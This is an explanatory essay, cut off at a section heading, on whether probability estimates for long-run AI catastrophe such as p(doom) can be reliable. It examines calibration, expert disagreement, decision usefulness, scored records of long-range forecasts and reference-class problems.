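# Can probability estimates for long-run AI futures be reliable when levels of abstraction and agent boundaries are uncertain?

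## What a long-run AI probability claims, and three tests of whether it is reliable

Many people who work on artificial intelligence estimate the probability of its distant outcomes, such as human extinction, people losing control of AI, or a lasting good future. The best known of these estimates is p(doom), a person's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or some equally permanent ruin, though speakers differ on what they include. According to the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, the term p(doom) began in the late 2000s as a joke among rationalists, an online community that favors explicit probabilities, and reached a wider public in 2023. It made headlines again in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company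 Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Harford (2026) discusses the post in *The problem with P(doom)*.

The published figures cover nearly the whole probability scale. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has given 99.99%, as Scribner (2026) reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gives 10–20%. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, describes the outcome only as "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gives zero, according to the Cosmos Institute. These figures differ partly because people disagree and partly because they are answering different questions.

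### Four parts of one claim

The claim that there is a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 has an outcome (extinction caused by AI), a horizon (the end of the century) and a credence (10%). It also rests on a set of possible futures, which speakers usually leave unstated. In some of these futures, governments halt the development of AI. In others, AI never gets much beyond the systems of 2026, or it surpasses people at everything. The speaker has spread belief over all of these futures and assigned a tenth of it to those in which AI causes human extinction.

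The same opinions can give different probabilities for different sets of futures. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that superhuman AI arrives by 2100, a 20% chance of extinction if it does, and no chance otherwise. This person's probability of extinction is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, across all futures this century, and 20% across those in which superhuman AI arrives. People may cite either figure as that person's p(doom).

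Human countermeasures make the set harder to define, a point a reader raised in a comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A forecaster can estimate the danger from asteroids as if nobody would try to deflect one, which is the right estimate for deciding whether to build a deflector. AI has no such baseline. People build it, and companies work on making it controllable because customers want products that follow instructions. So a forecaster has to guess how much safety work will happen anyway, and few state their guess.

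The Forecasting Research Institute has asked a standing panel of AI experts several versions of the question. The figures below are the panel's median answers from May and June 2026, as reported in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and a later post, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die before it ends.

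| Outcome | By the end of | Assumed AI progress to 2030 | Median expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | none specified | 62% |
| AI-caused catastrophe | 2030 | none specified | 0.3% |
| AI-caused catastrophe | 2050 | none specified | 2% |
| AI-caused catastrophe | 2100 | none specified | 5% |
| AI-caused catastrophe | 2100 | slow | 2% |
| AI-caused catastrophe | 2100 | rapid | 10% |

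Changing only the outcome moves the probability for 2050 from 62% to 2%. No row covers extinction, which is a far more extreme outcome than the death of a tenth of humanity. "Catastrophic" can also include much smaller harms. *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a study of 272 experts, reports a more than 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030 for 18 of 24 risks, but a million deaths or $100 billion in losses could be enough to count. A reader who compares that 10% with Hubinger's might wrongly conclude that the two estimates agree.

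A forecast's time horizon and the event it describes can also change when others repeat it. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but a few lines later changes it to "by 2030", which cuts the horizon by more than half. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes a 25% estimate of the chance of human extinction to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, while Scribner reports his estimate as a 10–25% chance of a catastrophic outcome, which is a broader category.

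### Frequency and degree of belief

In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt calculated from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. He was treating probability as frequency, which is how often something happens among many similar cases. Anyone with the same records could repeat the calculation. Car insurers do much the same when they price a policy from the accidents of similar drivers.

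A probability can also express a degree of belief. The Cosmos Institute gives the example of someone who says there is a 50% chance that this afternoon's meeting will be a waste of time. The speaker has no table of past meetings, only the agenda and some knowledge of who is coming. The formal rules require only that a person's credences be consistent with each other. They rule out giving 10% to extinction and 95% to survival, because the two add up to more than 100%, but they allow 10% and 90% as well as 90% and 10%.

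Every p(doom) is a degree of belief. Hinton himself told CNN that anyone who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". People can still fault a degree of belief for ignoring evidence or resting on a bad argument, as they would a doctor's opinion on an unusual case. The Cosmos Institute therefore goes too far when it concludes that a number cannot be wrong about the world, and so carries no information about it, if it only has to fit with the speaker's other numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor are just as hostile to p(doom) in policy, but they largely accept that one can in principle give a probability to a unique event. They object that the evidence about an AI catastrophe is too thin.

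Thin evidence can leave both the values in a model and the model's form uncertain. Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the values of the quantities in a model whose form is taken as given. Suppose a bus takes between 20 and 30 minutes, with every time in between equally likely, and a passenger boards 27 minutes before an appointment. The passenger knows how the trip works but not how long it will take, and the chance of arriving on time is 70%. Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about the form of the model, including its variables, agents and causal links. In the bus example, the city might have closed the road for a marathon, or the appointment might have moved online. The 70% estimate leaves out both possibilities, and timing buses for a year would not fix that.

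A precise probability can still be unreliable, because it depends on a framework, the basic concepts and causal assumptions someone uses to describe and predict the world. Narayanan and Kapoor recall a story in which Sherlock Holmes announces, before a stakeout, that his chance of catching the suspect is exactly two-thirds. He can be exact because he has deduced that the man is searching for a jewel inside one of six busts of Napoleon and is otherwise predictable. If the man wanted something else, Holmes's framework would be wrong and his estimate worthless.

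### Calibration

Critics and defenders of AI probabilities often misunderstand each other because "reliable" can mean at least three things. One is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies over many forecasts. If a forecaster says 17% on hundreds of occasions, the events should happen about 17% of the time. A single forecast cannot show whether someone is calibrated. A p(doom) of 30%, for example, is compatible with either outcome.

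Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record on other questions cannot reveal a habit of overstating small risks. That record matters because nobody would be left to score a forecast of extinction itself. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event they are asked about, and those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability. The other does too, except that she reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first outscores the second under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors most heavily, and about a trillion under the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and result.

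For a habit as mild as hers, that conclusion holds only if we compare average scores over all questions, and the two forecasters answer nearly all of those alike. An examiner who looked only at her 1% forecasts could see from a few thousand of them that they come true half as often as they should. If a forecaster says 1% when the true probability is one in a million, about three hundred such forecasts without a single event would be good reason to doubt those forecasts. But it is hard to find a few hundred settled questions that resemble extinction by AI.

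Forecasters who are good at one kind of question may not be good at another, and AI seems hard to forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a dashboard on which four language models forecast disasters. In September 2026, their median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 was 12.3%, well above the human panel's 5%. The institute argues that the models deserve attention partly because one of them matched superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, on its general benchmark in July. Yet *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that the best human and machine forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics, during 2026, and AI did solve one. One such miss proves little, since things with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but Alexander's worry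 is that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

### Agreement across reasonable frameworks

A probability estimate passes a test of agreement when people who start from different reasonable frameworks reach nearly the same figure from the same evidence. A framework is reasonable here if it is coherent and fits what has been observed so far about as well as its rivals do. For example, a physicist who thinks about spin and a gambler who thinks about past tosses will both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads. When reasonable frameworks disagree, the figure depends on which one the speaker picked, and a listener who hears only the figure cannot tell that it does.

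Forecasts of AI extinction do badly on this test even when everyone answers the same question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Participants had months to argue and could earn money by persuading one another, but few changed their minds.

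The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. In its report, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%, a ratio of about 170 to 1. The institute chose participants for their disagreement, so the ratio exaggerates the usual gap. The gap is still informative because, as Narayanan and Kapoor report, many of the differences went back to views of the world that extend well beyond AI, as we would expect if the groups were using different frameworks.

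One expert's error bars are a poor guide to this problem because they leave out disagreement between experts. On a wide range of questions about AI progress, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation in forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts.

Forecasters can also agree for bad reasons. Long-range tournaments sometimes reward people for predicting what other forecasters will say, because nobody can wait for the event. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that forecasters now have an obvious starting point in the medians from 2022. Estimates could converge over the next few rounds without anybody having learned anything.

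### Usefulness for decisions

A probability is useful if it helps someone choose better than they would have without it. A forecast can be calibrated without being useful. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a person decide whether to carry an umbrella that day. Forecasts can also be useful even when they disagree widely. If one forecaster says 40% and another says 80%, the person would take an umbrella in either case.

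Hinton defends his own number on roughly these grounds. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had called predictions of AI doom "hurtful" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*) and had dismissed Hinton's figure as unscientific. Hinton replied in a Guardian interview, covered by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网 in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), that he was not predicting anything. He wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, and he compared it to a car that you would not get into if you were told it had a 10% chance of rolling over.

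This defence gives up on calibration and hardly needs the estimates to agree, because a 2% or 40% risk would also keep most people out of the car. But people lose little by staying out of a car. Reducing AI risk may mean giving up much more, and then the size of the probability matters. The standard way to use a probability is to multiply it by the loss. With eight billion lives at stake, a 1% risk comes to 80 million expected deaths and a 0.01% risk to 800,000. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates this loose cannot justify a policy with downsides as large as those of restricting AI development, and that governments should prefer policies that make sense across the range of estimates. The same p(doom) could be good enough to support a precaution with small downsides but useless for deciding on one with large downsides.

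People who hear the figure also have to know what to do with it. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her outlook as techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor thought 15% was about a thousand times too high to call optimistic.

### When the description itself is in doubt

Harford retells a story from the management writer Kees van der Heijden about planners at a large maker of mainframe computers. They carefully forecast world demand for computing power, measured in millions of instructions per second, and the forecast might have been perfectly accurate. But they had not thought seriously about what form computing would take in the 1980s and 1990s, when that power could go into laptops and game consoles as easily as into mainframes. Their forecast therefore left out what the company needed to know, which was how much of the demand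 would be for mainframes.

A probability for AI in 2100 depends on a similar choice, made with much less information. The forecaster has to choose a level of abstraction (which variables describe the world and which details to leave out) and agent boundaries (what separates each agent from its environment). The "AI" in "AI causes human extinction" might be one system, a million copies of a program, or a company that runs largely on software. The central question is how the probability is affected when nobody knows at which level to describe the future or what the agents in it will be.

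## How accurate forecasts made years ahead have been

Calibration is the easiest of the three tests to check against the past, since anyone with a large set of old forecasts can count how many came true. But there are fewer forecasts to check at longer horizons. Forecasting websites score hundreds of predictions every few months. For 25-year horizons, the best evidence is one small study, and nothing comparable exists for forecasts to 2100, about 75 years away.

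### A few months ahead

Good forecasters clearly beat chance over a few months, and machines now do about as well. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs FutureEval, a contest between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots. In summer 2026 the professionals led by 0.26 points per question (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten. A year earlier the gap was 20 points.

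These contests ask about the near future. In the spring round, Metaculus asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. All 297 scored questions had answers by the end of May. Alexander thinks the next task is to learn how forecasting skill declines on less conventional questions.

### Why so few old forecasts can be scored

In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that relies on long-range forecasts, published Luke Muehlhauser's review *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* Muehlhauser examined past forecasts to find out how far to trust predictions of ten years or more, but he learned little from them.

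Many forecasts made years ahead were too vague to judge. One from 1964 was that a "central data storage facility with wide access" would come into use between 1971 and 1991. What we now call the internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the decade in which the forecast came true depends on whether wide access means thousands of users or billions. Another 1964 forecast was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which might or might not include a chess computer. Precise forecasts could also be hard to check. In 1967 someone predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over in 2000. Researchers who tried to check this found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which started counting at 15.

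Most of the old forecasters gave no probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Without a simple baseline for comparison, a high hit rate may only mean that the questions were easy.

Muehlhauser commissioned a study that scored several hundred old forecasts, and some of the scores were odd. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. The scorers read "in 1985 there will be" as "in 1985 there will first be", so they marked the forecast wrong by 13 years because the antennas were already in place in 1972. Another forecaster predicted in 1978 that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which seems close, but the scorers counted a miss because the share had already reached 55% in 1985.

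The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems in the project behind his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He asked experts precise questions about elections, economies and wars, and had them answer in probabilities. Tetlock later wrote that their accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser went back to the scores and found a smaller decline, from a level that was already low. Forecasts one or two years ahead accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes, and those made mostly three to five years ahead accounted for about 13%.

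### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Tetlock's project also included a few questions with much longer horizons, and the last of the 25-year ones came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a border would move or a region would break away. Everyone gave separate probabilities for the next 5, 10 and 25 years.

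The researchers chose these subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right, since nuclear status and borders change slowly and for fairly well-known reasons. They left out places such as Iceland, where the answer was obvious. Four participants in 1988 and 11 in 1997 specialized in nuclear proliferation, and nine in 1997 specialized in border conflicts. The others were well-educated generalists.

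The table shows average Brier scores. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and one who always says 50% gets 0.25. The last two columns show scores for two simple rules. One is to always set the probability of change to how often change actually occurred, which nobody could have known in advance. The other is to always predict that nothing will change.

| Subject | Years ahead | Specialists | Generalists | Actual frequency | No change |
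|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Forecasts about both nuclear weapons and borders became less accurate the further ahead they looked, and accuracy fell about two and a half times as fast for borders. Specialists were more accurate than generalists only on nuclear weapons. On the 25-year nuclear questions, specialists gave an average probability of 72% to changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't, while generalists gave 52% and 13%. When specialists put the chance of a change above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists, so they were not simply predicting proliferation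 everywhere.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the specialists had better science to draw on, because people understand what it takes to build a bomb better than they understand why regions secede. One participant wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were "on the edge of declaring" and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006.

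The study's main weakness is that those three were the only countries on the list to acquire nuclear weapons. The statistical test behind the specialists' advantage uses 126 data points, but it counts each candidate country at three horizons, and most candidates appear in both years. The test therefore provides much weaker evidence than 126 independent cases would.

The researchers also acknowledge that they had few participants, measured expertise crudely, and rushed people through at about one country a minute. Answers had to be multiples of 10%, so anyone who thought an event had a 3% chance had to write zero. Zeros made up 65% of all answers, which makes the study nearly useless for learning how well people judge small risks.

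Tetlock and colleagues nonetheless extended their accuracy curves to 50 and 100 years. On these projections, forecasts about borders would become no more accurate than always saying 50% shortly after the 50-year mark, while nuclear specialists would still beat that baseline after a century. However, the curves are drawn through only three points, and always saying 50% is a very poor way to forecast rare events. Always predicting no change would be a harder baseline to beat.

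### Adding up risk over time

Long horizons also require forecasters to combine yearly risks correctly. Suppose an event has probability f in any one year, and the years are independent. The chance that it never happens in T years is (1 − f)^T, so the chance that it happens at least once is 1 − (1 − f)^T. A 1% yearly risk therefore comes to 63.4% over a century. People who add the yearly risks get 100%, and people who average them get 1%.

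Tetlock and colleagues compared the participants' 10- and 25-year estimates with those the formula gave when applied to their five-year estimates. The average gap was 8 percentage points, slightly smaller than the 10-point gap for simple addition. Most people whose five-year estimates were 10% or more raised their later estimates too little, and the nuclear specialists came closest to the formula.

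The standing panel of AI experts does well by this standard. It gives a 2% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050. With a constant yearly risk, that would imply about 0.4% by 2030 and 6% by 2100, close to the panel's estimates of 0.3% and 5%. But a constant rate is a strange assumption for AI, where the danger presumably depends on what the systems of the day can do, so forecasts could fit the formula perfectly and still be wrong about the century.

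The 1997 participants also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Specialists gave 5% for the next ten years and generalists 13%. No one used one in that period, so the specialists scored better. Giving their forecasts more weight would barely change the estimate for a hundred years, because the two groups gave 40% and 42%.

The specialists' lead may not have meant much. Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores for an imaginary history with a nuclear war before 2007, and the specialists did worse than the generalists. With only one real history, nobody can tell whether the yearly risk of nuclear war was 5% and the world got lucky, or whether it was a billion times smaller. Forecasts of AI catastrophe have the same problem, because each year without a catastrophe improves the score of whoever gave the lowest probability, even if the risk was high.

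### The 2022 tournament and its first results

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament partly to test whether accuracy on near-term questions could identify the people to trust on long-term ones. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other fields. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave human extinction from any cause a 6% chance by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. For a global catastrophe, the figures were 20% and 9%.

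Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) note in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. But people who worried more about AI also tended to worry more about pandemics and nuclear weapons, which suggests that their answers reflected something broader than their knowledge of AI. Recruitment may partly explain this. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has a long-standing interest in extinction risks. Half of the experts also dropped out before the end.

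By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of these were about AI. Three concerned benchmark scores, and the fourth concerned a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students. The probabilities below are those each group gave to the actual outcomes, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

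| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts, but they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

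Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

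Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about existential risk, which is the most important result for p(doom). The most accurate quarter of participants did not lean clearly towards either high or low estimates. But a correlation could appear only if people with different fears also made different short-term forecasts, and on the whole they didn't. A passage from the tournament report, quoted by a reader under the announcement, describes "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators between those most and least worried about AI. If both groups expected much the same outcomes by 2025, those outcomes could not show which group was right about 2100.

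The experts' better results on AI are also weak evidence. On average, they gave the four outcomes a probability of 24.6%, compared with the other forecasters' 9.7%. But all four outcomes depended on faster progress in AI, so they are closer to one independent test than to four. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030.

### Which way the AI forecasts missed

AI forecasts have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. His forecasts were higher than most people's, but AI had already reached 40% by the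 end of 2025 and got to 94% in September 2026.

The worst miss also concerned mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem comparable to a Millennium Problem, and their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Problem in September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

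Todd says he made these errors because progress had sped up in 2024 and, in early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last. So he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the faster one. This was sensible, but it guaranteed a miss if either trend continued, and the faster one did.

Some forecasts were too aggressive. Todd found that the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website that tracks the loudest public predictions, had settled five by September, four of them as misses. The misses include Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Predictions chosen this way will include many that were too bold,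 so they are a poor guide to what the average forecaster thought.

Forecasts of AI's economic effects have been more accurate. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Forecasters can therefore be badly wrong about what AI can do but roughly right about its effects on the world so far, and a p(doom) estimate depends on both capabilities and effects.

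Even people who model AI progress full-time have had to revise their forecasts quickly. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published a scenario in 2025 in which AI transforms the world within a few years. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good that a leading AI company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that by August his median was November 2027, while his colleague Eli Lifland's was January 2030, with an 80% range from June 2027 to October 2070.

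The group revised its forecast again in November. The independent evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They all now think that AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development.

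METR's figure is itself an estimate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, so this was not a failed forecast in the ordinary sense. It does show how quickly confidence in a model can weaken. In August the forecasting group had set the model's date for the automated coder in three different ways, found similar answers, and called this a "somewhat encouraging sign" of robustness. But all three fed into the same model. In November the group looked for the mistake in both the model's parameters and its structure, and reached no firm conclusion.

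### Distance in years and distance in change

The nuclear specialists of 1997 forecast more accurately over 25 years than the tournament's experts did on AI over three. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the number of years ahead is a poor measure of how hard a forecast is. Between 1997 and 2022, the countries that might acquire nuclear weapons, the physics of a bomb and the meaning of a test all stayed much the same, so a specialist's knowledge from 1997 was still good in 2022. By contrast, much of what people knew about AI in 2022 was out of date by 2025.

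There is good evidence that forecasters have skill over months, at least on conventional questions. Over a few years, they do reasonably well on things that change steadily, though often no better than simple extrapolation of the trend, and they have done badly on AI. Over decades, the only study of much value found skill where the causes remained stable. An estimate for AI in 2100 has a longer horizon and a less stable subject than any of these forecasts, and no forecast that has been scored resembles it.

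Forecasters who have underestimated AI progress in the past few years have good reason to raise one part of their p(doom), the probability that superhuman AI arrives. In the earlier example, someone gives superhuman AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2100 and extinction a 20% chance if it does, or 10% overall. Raising the 50% to 95% would bring the total to 19%. Faster progress might also leave less time for safety work, which would be an argument for raising the 20% as well. But that argument doesn't rest on a track record, because nobody has ever scored a forecast like the 20%, and some critics think the past offers nothing to base one on.

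## Whether an event without precedent can be given a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster who gives superhuman AI a 20% chance of causing extinction can't justify the figure. They say there are only three ways to convince a sceptic of a probability: count similar past cases, as car insurers do, calculate the figure from a theory that both sides trust, or ask people to trust a forecaster who has been right before. For AI extinction, they say, there are no similar cases and no such theory. The forecaster also has no record of similar forecasts, and a good record on other subjects isn't enough, just as a record of predicting elections would persuade few people that aliens will land within a year.

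The argument so far concerns only what a sceptic has reason to believe. To reach a conclusion about policy, Narayanan and Kapoor add a principle of liberal democracy: the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government stopped companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download, for example, it would owe an explanation to everyone who benefits from those models. They conclude that forecasters can't supply that explanation, so governments shouldn't restrict AI based on estimates of p(doom). They don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise or as an aid to private decisions.

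### Past cases

A reference class is the set of similar past cases from which a forecaster takes a frequency. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander shows how easily people can pick one to suit their views. One class is the hundred or so major inventions humanity has made since agriculture, none of which has killed everyone. Another is the dozen or so times an intelligent species has given rise to a more intelligent one, as *Homo habilis* did to *Homo erectus*. By Alexander's account, the successor wiped out its predecessor each time. A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum essay *AI might kill everyone* starts instead from mammal species, which typically last about one million years.

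| Past cases | Record | Starting figure for extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Major inventions | about 100, none fatal to humanity | about 0% |
| More intelligent successor species | about 12, all fatal to the predecessor | about 100% |
| Mammal species | about a million years each | 0.001% per decade |

A short run of cases can't justify a probability of 0% or 100%. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary case in which the event happened and one in which it didn't. It gives 1/102, or about 1%, for the inventions and 13/14, or about 93%, for the successor species. The mammal figure is about 0.007% by 2100, so the highest starting point is more than ten thousand times the lowest.

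Each class also leaves out something important. The recorded history of inventions can't include one that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it. The successor species took over slowly, and nobody built them. The mammals had no technology. To choose between the inventions and the successor species, a forecaster has to decide whether advanced AI is more like a tool or a species, which is much of what people already disagree about.

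Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that this problem affects the definition of probability as frequency, and that the other main interpretations have their own versions of it, including the view that a probability is a degree of belief. The Cosmos Institute applies the point to AI, arguing that before forming a belief about a one-off event, a person has to decide what kind of event it is. Extinction by AI, for example, could be classed as a technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a species, or an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence.

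But Hájek's argument applies to every probability, including those people rightly trust. A driver belongs to one class by age, another by city and another by type of car, and insurers can still estimate the risk of an accident. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that switching between such classes might change the estimate by 20%, and they accept that AI differs from car accidents only in degree. Insurers also price thousands of policies at once. According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, statistical methods can reduce the reference class problem across many predictions but can't solve it for a single case. Extinction by AI is a single case, and its reference classes give enormously different estimates. A forecaster can still weigh the classes against each other, but the weights come from her own judgement.

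### Theory and extrapolation

Harford suggests that we might learn about large AI disasters from small ones, which people can observe. Scientists estimate the danger from asteroids in much this way. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as energy rises, so they can extrapolate to impacts nobody has seen. They can also use data from nuclear tests and some physics to work out how large an impact must be to raise enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor accept these estimates because an asteroid is a purely physical system.

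The same method works badly for human behaviour. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal tried it on terrorism, using data on more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years. Deaths per attack follow a power law, so the chance of an attack killing at least x people falls as a fixed power of x. Extending the trend to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction over the next 50 years.

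titotal recommends not taking that number very seriously. The data cover three powers of ten, and the extrapolation goes seven further. The exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period. Across seven powers of ten, that difference changes the result by a factor of 10^(7 × 1.5), or about 30 billion. AI has caused far fewer deaths than terrorism, and those deaths involve today's systems rather than the ones people fear.

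Some researchers have tried to work from theory, for example by assuming that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a human brain. Even if that assumption is right, it only helps to estimate when such AI will arrive, whereas the 20% is about what happens afterwards.

### Knight's distinction and the betting argument

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. The Cosmos Institute explains that under risk people can calculate the odds, as in roulette, while under uncertainty they can't, even in principle, because they understand the situation too poorly. *Dark Speculation* (2025) contrasts Knight's uncertainty, in which people can list the possible events but can't give them probabilities, with what Kay and King call "radical uncertainty", in which people can't even think of all the events. The paper argues that the most advanced AI may involve both.

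The classic reply to Knight is that people reveal their odds whenever they have to choose. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed this argument in the 1920s and 1930s. Suppose someone says that the chance of people landing on Mars by 2050 is unknowable, and a friend offers her a ticket that pays $100 if they do. She would probably buy it for $1 and refuse it at $99. The highest price she would pay, divided by $100, serves as her credence. Her prices also have to be consistent. If she would pay $60 for this ticket and $60 for one that pays $100 if nobody lands by then, buying both would lose her $20 whether or not anyone lands.

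The argument does not prove that she needs a single probability, because a range of odds would also protect her from exploitation. She could buy the ticket at any price up to $20, sell it at any price above $70, and refuse to trade in between.

Extinction is also a poor subject for a bet, since nobody could collect. Two people can get around this by paying in advance, so that the more worried one takes $100 now and repays it with a bonus in 2100 if humanity still exists. If p is the probability of extinction, the fair repayment before interest is $100/(1 − p), which is $111 for a 10% risk and $101 for a 1% risk. But over 75 years, a disagreement of 0.13 percentage points about the yearly interest rate would change the repayment by as much as the difference between those two risks, so the bet would reveal very little about what either person thinks of AI.

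Radical uncertainty prevents us from assigning a probability to a possibility nobody has thought of, but not to "human extinction by 2100", an outcome we can name even if we can't list all the ways it might happen. The dispute is then about how confident anyone can be in that probability when many of the paths are unknown. *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* suggests that people who seem to be arguing about AI risk are often actually disagreeing about how much Knightian uncertainty is justified.

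### Whether the world can correct the number

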